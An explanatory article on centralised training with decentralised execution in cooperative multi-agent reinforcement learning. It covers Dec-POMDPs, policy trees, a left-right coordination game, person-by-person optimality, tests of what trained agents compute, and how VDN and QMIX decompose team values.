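# Where coordination is computed under centralised training with decentralised execution

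## What does it mean to train agents together and let them act apart?

Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is a way of teaching a team of agents to work together. An agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions, such as the controller of one robot or of one unit in a video game. During training, which usually happens in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use information from the whole team. Afterwards, each agent acts using only its own observations. CTDE is a form of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents improve by trial and error. It suits jobs where teammates cannot communicate freely while they act. *Rehearsal Based Multi-agent Reinforcment Learning of Decentralized Plans* (Kraemer and Banerjee, 2013) gives the example of robots searching a disaster area for survivors. The robots have to spread out and travel deep under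 rubble, and either can interfere with their radio communication.

### A shared reward and a partial view

The usual mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it for a team that earns one common reward. In the version that Amato (2026) gives in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, it has these parts:

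- $n$ agents, each with its own set of actions;
- a set of states. The current state $s$ is the *global state*, the full description of the environment, and the agents do not observe it directly;
- a transition function $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, the probability that the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ moves the environment from $s$ to $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, which gives a single number for the whole team;
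- an observation function $O(\mathbf{a}, s', \mathbf{o})$, the probability of the joint observation $\mathbf{o} = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$, of which agent $i$ receives only $o_i$;
- a horizon (the number of steps) and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A single observation seldom reveals the environment's state, so an agent usually benefits from remembering what came before. Agent $i$'s *local history*, $h_i$, is everything it has done and observed so far in an episode. Its local policy $\pi_i$ maps that history to an action, or to a probability for each action. The *joint policy* is the set of all agents' local policies. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected *return*, the discounted sum of rewards $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ over an episode.

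The name "joint policy" can mislead, because it suggests something that sits above the agents. It is only a list. When the policies involve chance, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008) explain in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* that agents who know only their own observations and actions have no common signal on which to condition their choices. Teammates therefore cannot make a joint random choice during an episode unless the environment happens to show them all the same random signal.

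Finding a good joint policy is very hard, even for a planner that knows the whole model. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is hard for nondeterministic exponential time with as few as two agents, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. For example, suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations. By a formula in Amato, each agent has 128 deterministic policies over three steps, so the team has 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps, the team has about 4.6 quintillion. Once a good joint policy has been found, though, running it takes little computation, because each agent just looks up what to do after its own history.

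### Some terms from reinforcement learning

In current work the policies are neural networks, and a few terms come up constantly.

A *policy network* takes in what an agent has observed and outputs a probability for each action. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that actions that led to high returns become more likely.

A *recurrent network* carries an internal state from one time step to the next and updates it with every new observation, so the state serves as a compressed local history. A *reactive policy* is simpler and uses only the current observation. Amato warns that reactive policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, though they do well where past observations add nothing useful.

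An *action value*, written $Q(h, a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ after history $h$ and then following a given policy. An agent with a network that estimates action values (a Q-network) needs no separate policy network, since it can take the action with the highest value. A team also has a joint action value, $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, over all agents' histories and actions. The joint action value quickly becomes unwieldy because five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions.

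The *advantage* of an action is $A(h, a) = Q(h, a) - V(h)$, where $V(h)$ is the expected return of the agent's current policy after history $h$. If the expected return is 10 and an action would raise it to 12, the advantage of that action is 2. *Actor-critic* methods use a value estimator, the critic, to evaluate actions, and train the policy network, the actor, to make those with a positive advantage more likely.

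*Parameter sharing* means that all agents use the same network weights. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents can still behave differently because each receives its own observations, and so develops its own internal state, and because the network can also take the agent's index number as an input, which lets agents specialise. Sharing leaves fewer weights to learn and speeds up training. The practice is still common. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a single Q-network on the experience of every agent, and describes the result as more data-efficient but less specialised to each agent's role. Nothing passes between the copies during execution. Each agent has the same weights as its teammates, but lacks the observations it would need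 to compute their actions.

### From planning to rehearsal to deep networks

The idea of solving a problem for the whole team and then giving each member part of the solution is older than reinforcement learning. Amato traces it to the economics and control theory of team decisions in the 1950s and 1960s. It entered artificial intelligence with the Dec-POMDP. In the conference version of the 2002 paper, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman describe their subject as centralised planning for distributed agents and illustrate it with two robots pushing a box. Communicating takes time the robots could spend pushing, so a planner has to decide in advance what each will do between messages.

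Oliehoek and colleagues describe a planner that works off-line with the entire model, then distributes the plans to agents that "merely execute the plans on-line". During execution, each agent in their set-up knows its own history and the joint policy, so it knows how its teammates would react to any given history. Agents trained with deep networks normally aren't given the joint policy.

Planning of this kind needs a complete model of the environment, which is often unavailable. Early reinforcement learning for Dec-POMDPs removed the need for a model, but it made agents learn under the same restrictions that they would face in execution. Kraemer and Banerjee saw no reason to impose those restrictions during training. Agents could learn with help that they will not have in execution, just as actors rehearse with prompters and feedback that they will not have in performance. They presented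 the idea in a 2013 workshop paper and then, with a convergence result, in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Rehearsal for Decentralized Planning* (2016).

One of their test problems shows what rehearsal has to achieve. Two small robots must turn until they face each other and then both declare that they are done. The only clue is an infrared signal, which gets through if the robots are aligned and exactly one of them is sending. In a laboratory, a computer with an overhead camera can tell each robot the true state and what the other robot just did. The algorithm of Kraemer and Banerjee first learns the task as though this information would always be there. The robots find out that declaring "done" pays when they are aligned, but they have no way yet of telling when that is. In the second stage each robot also learns how well its own history $h$ predicts the state $s$ and the other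 robot's action $a^-$, and computes the values that it will use in execution:

$$Q(h, a) = \sum_{s} \sum_{a^-} P(s, a^- \mid h)\, Q(s, h, a, a^-)$$

Averaging like this over what an agent cannot see, with each possibility weighted by how likely it is given what the agent can see, is called *marginalising*. The hidden state and the teammate's action appear only on the right of the equation, so the agent can use the finished values without the camera.

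Foerster and colleagues then trained deep networks to communicate, using what they called centralised learning but decentralised execution. During learning, the agents' messages were real numbers, and corrections could pass from the receiver's network back to the sender's. During execution, the messages were simple discrete signals. A year later, *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) adopted the framework under its present name and gave the critic extra information about the other agents' policies. The best-known methods since then are VDN and QMIX, which combine per-agent values into a team value, and MAPPO, which trains policy networks using a centralised critic.

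Amato knows of no formal definition of CTDE, despite its popularity. Amato interprets the term broadly, to include any information or coordination that is available during learning but not during execution, so parameter sharing alone would count. This definition excludes centralised execution, where a single controller sees everything and picks every agent's action, and fully decentralised training, where each agent learns separately from the start.

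CTDE remains the default. Amato (September 2026) calls it by far the most popular form of multi-agent reinforcement learning, and *SACHI* (2026), which proposes a new way for agents to exchange information, calls it the dominant framework for cooperative work. However, *Coordination Matters* (2026) compared nine methods, some centralised throughout, some decentralised throughout and some CTDE, and found that no group did best on every measure.

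### The usual test environments

Researchers try these methods out on a fairly small stock of games and simulations.

- **SMAC**, from *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), consists of battles in the strategy game StarCraft II in which each agent controls one unit with a limited field of view.
- **SMACv2**, from *SMACv2* (2022), is a revision that varies unit types and starting positions at random.
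- **SMAX** imitates the SMAC battles in a fast simulator that does not need the StarCraft game.
- **MPE**, the multi-agent particle environments, are flat worlds in which simple round bodies move about, for instance to cover a set of landmarks between them.
- **Overcooked** puts two cooks in a cramped kitchen, where they have to prepare and deliver soups without getting in each other's way.
- **Hanabi** is a cooperative card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints.
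- **MaBrax** divides the joints of one simulated robot body among several agents.

### One step of training, one step of execution

For example, in one SMAC battle, three stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five zealots, which have to come close to do damage. The stalkers need to "kite" the zealots, which means they keep retreating and shooting so that the zealots never quite catch up. Suppose the team learns with QMIX, as described in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020).

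Each stalker's network receives that stalker's own observation, updates its internal state and outputs a value for every available action. The stalker usually takes the action with the highest value, but occasionally takes a random one to explore. The game then advances and the team receives one reward. The training program records all three observations, all three actions, the reward and the global state, which includes enemies that no stalker could see.

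Later the program draws a recorded episode, runs each stalker's observations through its network again, and picks out the values of the actions the stalkers took. A *mixing network* combines these three values into one team value, using weights that depend on the global state. The program compares the team value with a target, which is the reward received plus a discounted estimate of the team value one step later. It propagates the error back through the mixing network into the stalkers' own networks. Each stalker's weights therefore change in response to an error that depends on what the other two saw and did.

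MAPPO instead trains a centralised critic that uses team-wide information to estimate expected return. Advantages computed from these estimates are then used to update the policy networks.

An execution step is much shorter. A stalker's network receives the stalker's observation, updates its internal state and outputs a value for each action, and the stalker takes the action with the highest value. The weights no longer change, and no reward is needed because, as Amato points out, only the learning algorithm used it.

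| Component | What it receives in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own network | That agent's observations and past actions | Stays, with fixed weights |
| Mixing network (QMIX) | One value per agent, plus the global state | Discarded |
| Centralised critic (MAPPO) | Team-wide information | Discarded |
| Learning algorithm | Observations and actions of all agents, the reward, often the global state | Stops running |

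The three stalkers fight without a commander, a communication channel or a view of the whole field. If one retreats just as another turns to fire, nothing outside the two of them checked that those actions fit together. This raises the question of where their coordination is computed. It may have been fixed during training, or each network may predict its teammates' next actions as the fight goes on. There may also be no plan anywhere, only habits that suit each other because they formed together.

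## What would separate a compiled joint plan from a co-adapted reflex?

A *compiled joint plan* is a set of separate policies produced by optimising the team's joint behaviour beforehand, so the agents do no joint planning during execution. A *co-adapted reflex* is a direct response to local input that works because the teammates' policies developed alongside it. The same policy for one of the three stalkers can fit both descriptions, because "compiled plan" describes how the policy was produced, while "reflex" describes how the agent responds to its input and which teammates that response suits.

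The contrast runs together three questions:

- Where did the optimisation of the joint behaviour happen, in training (or planning in advance) or in execution?
- What does each agent compute while it acts?
- Does its success depend on particular teammates?

Quite different things could be going on inside an agent while it acts:

- A *script* ignores observations and depends at most on the agent's identity and the time step. Planners also call it an open-loop plan.
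- A *reactive rule* uses the current observation and no memory.
- *Memory of hidden facts* means that the agent carries information about something it can't see now, such as an enemy that has walked out of view.
- A *teammate model* is information about a teammate's abilities, intentions or next actions that the agent uses to choose.
- *Lookahead* means that the agent works out what would follow from different actions before it takes one. In the general scheme of *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), which concerns single agents with a partial view, a planning phase and an execution phase alternate at every time step.

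An agent can combine several of these. For example, a recurrent network might follow a fixed opening and only later use information stored in its memory.

### Policy trees

Offline planning for Dec-POMDPs gives a clear example of a policy that is both a plan and a reflex. The planner usually writes each agent's policy as a *policy tree*, in which each node holds an action and each branch represents a possible next observation. The agent starts at the root, takes the action there, follows the branch matching its next observation, and repeats this until the tree ends. With two possible observations, a three-step tree has seven nodes, according to a formula in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007). If each node can hold either of two actions, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible trees. The tree needs no branches for the agent's own actions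 because, as Oliehoek and colleagues explain, an agent with a deterministic policy can infer its past actions from its observations.

One of their test problems puts two agents in a hallway with two doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. Each agent can listen or open a door. When both listen, each hears the tiger on its correct side 85% of the time, but neither knows what the other heard. Opening the treasure's door together earns a larger reward than opening it alone, and opening the tiger's door together brings a smaller penalty. A simple three-step tree would have an agent listen twice, open the door away from the tiger if both sounds came from the same side, and otherwise listen again. To evaluate a pair of such trees, the planner has to account for every combination of sounds the agents might hear, including those in which one opens a door while the other is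 still listening. During execution, each agent only follows the branches of its tree that match the sounds it hears.

The tree is therefore a compiled joint plan. It is also a lookup table that turns local input into an action, and it works because the other agent holds the matching tree. A learning algorithm might find the same pair of trees by trial and error, and the agents' behaviour would be the same. A policy tree can also be computed either in advance or at the moment of decision. The single-agent planner in *DESPOT* (2016) searches a tree of possible futures when it has to act and produces a policy tree, the same kind of object that an offline planner would have stored.

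If every agent can see the full state, an agent doesn't even have to keep track of its place in a tree. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, points out that a central policy that maps states to joint actions then splits trivially into one policy per agent. Each agent reacts to the current state, and together they carry out the central plan exactly.

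### The left-right game

A small game shows what happens when the agents do not see the same things. The correct side is left or right with equal probability. Agent 1 sees which side is correct, while agent 2 gets a signal that is accurate 70% of the time. Both agents choose a side simultaneously, without communicating. The team earns 10 if both choose the correct side, 6 if both choose the wrong side, and nothing if they choose different sides.

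A controller that sees the side and moves both agents earns 10 every time. Separate agents can't do that. Each has four deterministic policies, which makes sixteen pairs, with these expected returns:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 always left | Agent 2 always right | Agent 2 follows its signal | Agent 2 goes against its signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | **8** | 0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Always right | 0 | **8** | 4.4 | 3.6 |
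| Goes to the correct side | 5 | 5 | **7** | 3 |
| Goes to the wrong side | 3 | 3 | 1.8 | **4.2** |

The script "both always left" earns 10 half the time and 6 the other half, so 8 on average. When each agent follows what it sees, they meet on the correct side 70% of the time and earn 7 on average. Separate agents can't do better than 8 by choosing randomly, because random choices can't improve on the best result in the table. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic.

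Agent 1 observes the correct side every time, but in the best plan it ignores that observation and walks to the left, because agent 2 will be there. Left is the wrong side half the time. So an agent that ignores its observations may be carrying out the best available joint plan.

Which arrangement is better depends on both the signal's accuracy and the payoffs. If the signal is right with probability $q$, following it earns $10q$ and the script still earns 8, so following is better only if $q$ is above 0.8. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a similar problem in which two rescuers each get a signal that is right 80% of the time and have to choose a door. They score 10 if both choose the victim's door and −10 if both choose the empty one. If splitting up scores −20, following the signals gives −0.4 and ignoring them gives 0. If splitting up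 scores only −2, following equally accurate signals gives 5.36. Garrido-Merchán advises readers of benchmark results to ask about the penalty for miscoordination before asking whether the agents learned to use their observations.

### Person-by-person optimality

In each of the table's bold entries, neither agent can raise the return by changing its policy alone. If both are following and agent 2 switches to "always left", the return drops from 7 to 5. If agent 1 makes the switch, it drops to 4.4. The drop is larger when either agent leaves the "always left" script, from 8 to at most 5. Even the arrangement where both agents try to go to the wrong side is stable, with a return of 4.2.

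Economists had a concept for this long before deep learning. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of teams, which Radner describes as groups of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, summarises their work and defines a "person-by-person satisfactory" rule, now more often called *person-by-person optimal*. Write $V$ for the team's expected return. A joint policy $\pi^*$ is person-by-person optimal if

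$$V(\pi_1^*, \dots, \pi_i^*, \dots, \pi_n^*) \;\ge\; V(\pi_1^*, \dots, \pi_i, \dots, \pi_n^*)$$

for every agent $i$ and every policy $\pi_i$ it could use instead. Game theorists would call this a Nash equilibrium of a game in which all players have the same payoff, as *Deviation Between Team-Optimal Solution and Nash Equilibrium in Flow Assignment Problems* (2025) notes.

The best joint policy always passes this test, because if one agent could do better by changing alone, the whole team would do better. But a policy can pass the test and still be arbitrarily worse than the best one. Garrido-Merchán gives a game in which two agents receive nothing if both choose 0, $K$ if both choose 1, and a penalty if they differ. Both choosing 0 is person-by-person optimal however large $K$ is.

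For some teams, the distinction disappears. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014) recounts Radner's 1962 proof that, for a class of teams with smooth, strictly convex costs, the person-by-person optimum is unique and is the best joint policy. In these teams, no agent's information depends on what another agent does. The left-right game has that property too, but its choices are discrete, so the agents cannot move from left to right through a series of small improvements. If they could stand anywhere along a line, and the cost grew with the square of their distance from each other and from the correct point, they could reach the best arrangement by small adjustments.

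A compiled joint plan need not be the best one, because planners can settle on a worse plan just as learners can. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) describes a family of planners that find the best policy for one agent while holding the others fixed, then do the same for the next agent, until no policy changes. If a planner of this kind starts the left-right game from "both follow", it stops immediately with a return of 7.

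Gradient-based learning has the same trouble. Suppose that both agents begin by choosing sides at random. When left is correct, agent 1 can expect 5 from going left and 3 from going right, since agent 2 will be on either side half the time. After a left signal, agent 2 can expect 4.4 from going left and 3.6 from going right. Each therefore starts to lean towards what it sees, and the more one leans, the more it pays the other to do the same. An exact policy gradient takes them all the way to following, and to a return of 7. (In a real training run, noise in the sampled episodes might tip them into one of the scripts instead.)

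Getting from there to 8 would mean going through something worse. If each agent independently plays "always left" in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes and follows in the rest, the expected return is

$$7 - 4.6\,\varepsilon + 5.6\,\varepsilon^2$$

This falls until $\varepsilon$ is about 0.41 and climbs back to 7 only at about 0.82. A learner that makes small improvements won't cross the dip. It would similarly be stuck on "always left" if the signal became perfect, even though following it would then earn 10.

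Established algorithms behave like this too. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses a one-step game in which two agents earn 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B and 20 if both choose C. The agents start with a 60% chance of choosing A. By exact calculation, MAPPO and a related method, HAPPO, converge on A and a reward of 5, since any agent that departs from A alone lowers the reward. That starting point favours A, but *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (2022) proves that in some tasks a multi-agent policy gradient fails to reach the best joint policy from a whole region of starting points, given small enough learning steps. The same problem can arise without an explicit penalty for mismatched actions. In an example from *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026),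 each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action, and the agents affect each other only through later states, yet gradient learning that starts near the worse joint policy still moves towards it.

Researchers have proposed remedies. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds a bonus for unpredictable choices, so that the agents keep trying neglected actions, and reaches the reward of 20 in its own game. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains each agent on the assumption that its teammates will do their part in the best outcome, and found the best stable outcome in all 21 two-by-two games it was tried on. In the left-right game, though, this assumption could easily mislead agent 1, which would expect agent 2 to be at the correct side even though agent 2 has no reliable way of knowing which side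 that is.

### The answers vary independently

Variations on the game show that knowing the answer to one of the three questions does not settle the others.

| Case | Joint behaviour optimised | Computation while acting | Suitable teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner gives both agents the script "always left" | Before execution | Script | Those who go left |
| Two learners settle on following what they see | Before execution | Reactive rule | Those who also follow |
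| Each agent searches for the best pair of policies just before it chooses | During execution | Lookahead | Those whose search picks the same side |
| Over many rounds, a trained agent keeps track of where its teammate goes and joins it | Before execution | Teammate model | Those who keep to either side |
| Two robots each switch on their own lamp at step three, and the team earns 1 per lamp | Before execution | Script | Any |

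The agents that search just before choosing do all their planning during execution, but they still need a *convention*, a way of coordinating that works only if all teammates share it. Their search finds two equally good scripts, "both left" and "both right", and unless both agents break the tie in the same way, they split up and earn nothing. They need a convention just as much as agents with fixed scripts do, whereas the robots with the lamps run scripts and need none.

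Dependence on teammates is also a matter of degree. Followers from two separate training runs can swap places without loss, because "go where the evidence points" is the same policy in both runs. Paired with a teammate who always goes left, a follower still earns 5 as agent 1 or 4.4 as agent 2, while an agent that always goes right earns 0. Saying which teammates a policy works with is more informative than calling it dependent or independent.

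### What would count as evidence

A high return is little help in working out what a trained team's agents compute. A return of 8 in the left-right game could come from agents that each follow a script, agents that predict each other, or agents that search and break ties the same way. Each kind of computation needs its own test.

For a script, the direct test is to replace an agent's observations with ones from other episodes at the same time step. If its actions stay the same, it is running a script, at least in the situations tested. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, train "blind" agents that receive no observations at all. If a blind team does well, the task can be done without looking, though agents that can see may still be using what they see. Tessera and colleagues also measure the *mutual information* between observations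 and actions,

$$I(O;A) = \sum_{o,a} p(o,a)\,\log\frac{p(o,a)}{p(o)\,p(a)}$$

which is zero when observations give no clue to actions. For agent 1 in the left-right game it is zero under "always left" and one bit (with logarithms to base 2) under following. In longer tasks this measure can mislead. If two agents each run a timed script and one of them sees the other, its observations will correlate with its actions simply because both follow the clock. Only changing the observations would show that it ignores them.

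Two episodes that reach the same current observation by different routes can distinguish a reactive rule from memory. An agent with a reactive rule chooses the same way in both, so an agent whose choice differs is using its past. Resetting a recurrent network's internal state mid-episode is a cruder test, because the network may have been using that state only to count steps. Showing memory of a hidden fact requires the action to change with that fact. For example, a stalker with the same view in two episodes would need to act differently depending on whether it had seen a zealot disappear to the left or to the right. Tessera and colleagues compare recurrent agents with agents without memory. If both do equally well, the task doesn't require memory, but the recurrent agents could still be using it.

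It is harder to show that an agent models its teammate. One version of agent 1 might follow a fixed script, "left", while another predicts that agent 2 will go left and picks the better side given that prediction. If agent 2 always went left, the two versions would behave identically however many rounds were played. If agent 2 changed to always going right and agent 1 could see the result of each round, the predicting version would eventually follow and the scripted one would not. That switch would still be weak evidence of a teammate model, because a reactive rule such as "go where your teammate went last time" would also produce it. The tester therefore has to keep the latest observation the same and vary only the teammate's earlier behaviour.

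Information about a teammate can also be confused with information about the world. If agent 2 could see agent 1 set off to the left, it would learn where agent 1 is going and, if agent 1 normally goes to the correct side, which side is correct. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to send agent 1 the wrong way. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity, might recover agent 2's next action from agent 1's network. That would show that the information is there, but to show that agent 1 uses it, an experimenter would have to alter the information and see agent 1's choice change accordingly.

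One way to detect lookahead is to change the consequences of actions and tell the agent about the change without retraining it. For example, if the payoff for meeting on the wrong side drops from 6 to 2, the script is worth 6, and following, still worth 7, becomes the better arrangement. Agents that plan from the stated payoffs would switch at once, while agents with a fixed rule would keep going left. A network trained on many versions of the game, with the payoffs as part of its input, might also switch, so the new payoffs should lie outside its training data. Varying the agent's computing time also helps, because cutting a search short should sometimes change the choice.

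Ordinary episodes can't distinguish a compiled joint plan from a co-adapted reflex. Oliehoek and colleagues observe that policies behave identically if they differ only after histories that never occur. So a table that stores a planner's choices for every situation the team normally meets will match the planner in all of those situations.

*Cross-play*, which pairs agents from different training runs, tests only whether success depends on particular partners. A script for left paired with a script for right earns 0, and so do two lookahead agents that break the tie differently. If a planner and a learning algorithm could have produced the same policies, no test of the finished agents can determine where the joint behaviour was optimised, so one has to look at how the team was made.

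## How do VDN and QMIX turn a joint value into separate decisions?

VDN (value-decomposition networks) and QMIX both learn a joint action value for the whole team. They build it from per-agent values so that each agent can find its part of the best joint action by itself. Researchers call this approach *value decomposition*.

### VDN adds the agents' values up

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, designed VDN to avoid two failures. They trained pairs of agents in small mazes where each agent saw only a few squares around it and both received the same reward. When a single learner chose both agents' actions, one agent often became "lazy". Once its teammate had learned something useful, its own exploration mostly got in the teammate's way and lowered the reward, so it learned to do very little. When the agents learned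 separately, each received rewards that its teammate had earned out of its sight and could not tell these from rewards it had earned itself.

VDN assumes that the joint action value is roughly a sum with one term per agent:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

VDN trains the sum of the agents' values on the team reward and learns each agent's value as a by-product, so nobody has to design individual rewards. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes this as learned credit assignment, in which an agent's share of the credit depends on how well its own state and action predict the team's return. In the maze experiments, value decomposition did much better than either alternative.

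Amato points out that each $Q_i$ is strictly a utility, not an action value, because it does not estimate any particular expected return. If one agent's values all went up by 5 and a teammate's all went down by 5, $Q_{tot}$ would stay the same, and so would both agents' choices.

### The individual-global-max condition

What makes separate choices safe is a property that Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named *individual-global-max*:

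$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\big)$$

If every agent takes the action with the highest value on its own list, the resulting joint action has the highest team value. A sum has this property because each term depends on only one agent's action, so maximising each term maximises the total.

The condition also reduces the computation needed for training. The target for $Q_{tot}$ depends on the team value of the best joint action at the next step, and the program can find that joint action by taking each agent's highest-valued action instead of comparing all the combinations.

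### QMIX lets the state set the weights

A sum is more than the condition requires. Rashid and colleagues, who introduced QMIX in 2018, observed that it is enough for the team value never to fall when one agent's value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

This is because the agents can start from any joint action and switch, one at a time, to their own highest-valued actions without ever lowering $Q_{tot}$. The resulting joint action is therefore at least as good as any other.

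QMIX enforces this *monotonicity* through the design of its mixing network. If $\mathbf{q}$ is the list of the agents' values for the actions they took, the network computes

$$Q_{tot} = \mathbf{w}_2(s) \cdot g\big(W_1(s)\,\mathbf{q} + \mathbf{b}_1(s)\big) + b_2(s)$$

where $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Small additional networks, called hypernetworks, read the global state $s$ and output the weights $W_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}_1$ and $b_2$. An absolute value keeps the weights from going negative, while the offsets can have either sign. The state goes in through the hypernetworks because it would otherwise have to obey the monotonicity rule too, and there is no reason why the team's prospects should only ever rise with, say, an enemy's x-coordinate.

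The choice of $g$ matters as well. A common function called ReLU outputs zero for all negative inputs. Rashid and colleagues avoided it because it could cut every agent off from the training signal, and used ELU, which flattens out gradually below zero. (The simplified mixer printed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ReLU all the same.)

### What reaches an agent during training

Let $y$ be the target, $\delta = y - Q_{tot}$ the team's prediction error, and $\theta_i$ the weights of agent $i$'s network. Training reduces $\delta^2$, and the chain rule gives the gradient for agent $i$:

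$$\frac{\partial\, \delta^2}{\partial \theta_i} = -2 \; \underbrace{\delta}_{\text{team's error}} \; \underbrace{\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}}_{\text{slope}} \; \underbrace{\frac{\partial Q_i(h_i, a_i)}{\partial \theta_i}}_{\text{agent's own network}}$$

The error is the same for everyone. The last factor involves only the agent's own history, action and weights. The slope is what distinguishes the two methods. In VDN it is always 1. In QMIX, differentiating the mixing network gives

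$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} = \sum_k w_{2,k}(s)\; g'(z_k)\; W_{1,ki}(s), \qquad \mathbf{z} = W_1(s)\,\mathbf{q} + \mathbf{b}_1(s)$$

so it depends on the state and, through $\mathbf{z}$, on the values of all the agents.

For example, suppose the three stalkers' mixer outputs a team value of 7 and the target is 10. In VDN, each stalker's network receives the difference, 3, and raises the value of the action it took. In QMIX, slopes of 0.5, 1 and 0.1 would turn that 3 into 1.5, 3 and 0.3. QMIX can therefore make one stalker learn much more than another from the same moment of the battle. But because no slope is negative, it can't raise the value of one stalker's action while lowering the value of another's mistake.

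So at each time step an agent's network receives one number from the rest of the system. The global state helps determine that number, but the number does not describe the state. A strongly negative one might be due to an enemy the stalker could not see, a teammate's mistake or bad luck. Rashid and colleagues compare the mixing network to a manager that needs only the agents' values and returns only gradients. An agent can learn about the unseen parts of the battle only from many such numbers, each paired with one of its own histories.

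The design also keeps the state out of the agents' choices. When a team value depends on the state, the joint action that maximises it could in principle be the best one for a team that *sees* the state, which is no use to a team that doesn't. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that QMIX avoids this. Whatever the state, the highest team value belongs to the combination of the agents' favourites, and those depend only on local histories. (Experiments that replace the mixer's state input come up in a later section.)

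### What the extra flexibility is good for

Rashid and colleagues built a two-step game in which VDN ranks the second-step actions correctly but still makes the wrong choice in the first step. Agent 1 first picks one of two rooms. In the first room, the team earns 7 whatever it does. In the second room, it earns 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. They trained both methods on random actions for 5,000 episodes, so that neither could fail for lack of exploration.

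The best additive fit to the second room gives "both B" a value of 6.5, and VDN learned 6.51. Both of its agents would correctly choose B there, but 6.5 is less than the first room's value of 7, so agent 1 takes the first room. QMIX learned the correct value of 8 and chose the second room. Errors in the size of the team value therefore matter even when each agent ranks its actions correctly, because training uses that value to evaluate the actions taken one step earlier.

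In the StarCraft battles of SMAC, QMIX also clearly outperformed VDN, yet its mixing was almost always close to linear, so the effect of a change in one agent's value on the joint value hardly depended on its teammates' values. A version of QMIX whose mixer had two linear layers and no nonlinear function between them kept most of the advantage over VDN. Rashid and colleagues conclude that the extra layer helped mainly by making the mixer easier to train.

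### A payoff table that defeats both methods

Monotonicity rules out tasks in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. Son and colleagues illustrate the trouble with a one-step game for two agents:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

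Suppose that training samples all nine cells equally often. The best additive fit to a cell is then its row's average plus its column's average minus the overall average. Row A averages −5.33, rows B and C average −4, the columns do the same, and the whole table averages −4.44. The fitted values are:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | −6.2 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
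| **Agent 1: B** | −4.9 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −4.9 | −3.6 | −3.6 |

The fit gives its lowest value to the cell with the highest payoff, so both agents avoid A and the team earns 0 instead of 8. When Son and colleagues trained VDN on 20,000 random steps, it gave the best cell a value of −5.42, and its agents chose C and B.

A row's average is agent 1's expected payoff when its teammate picks at random. Each agent therefore ranks its actions by how well they do on average against its teammate's behaviour in the training data. If both agents try A with probability $p$, A is worth $20p - 12$ on average and B is worth $-12p$, so A ranks higher once $p$ exceeds 3/8. Random play gives $p = 1/3$, just below that threshold. A VDN team will keep choosing A if it already favours it, and will otherwise learn to avoid it.

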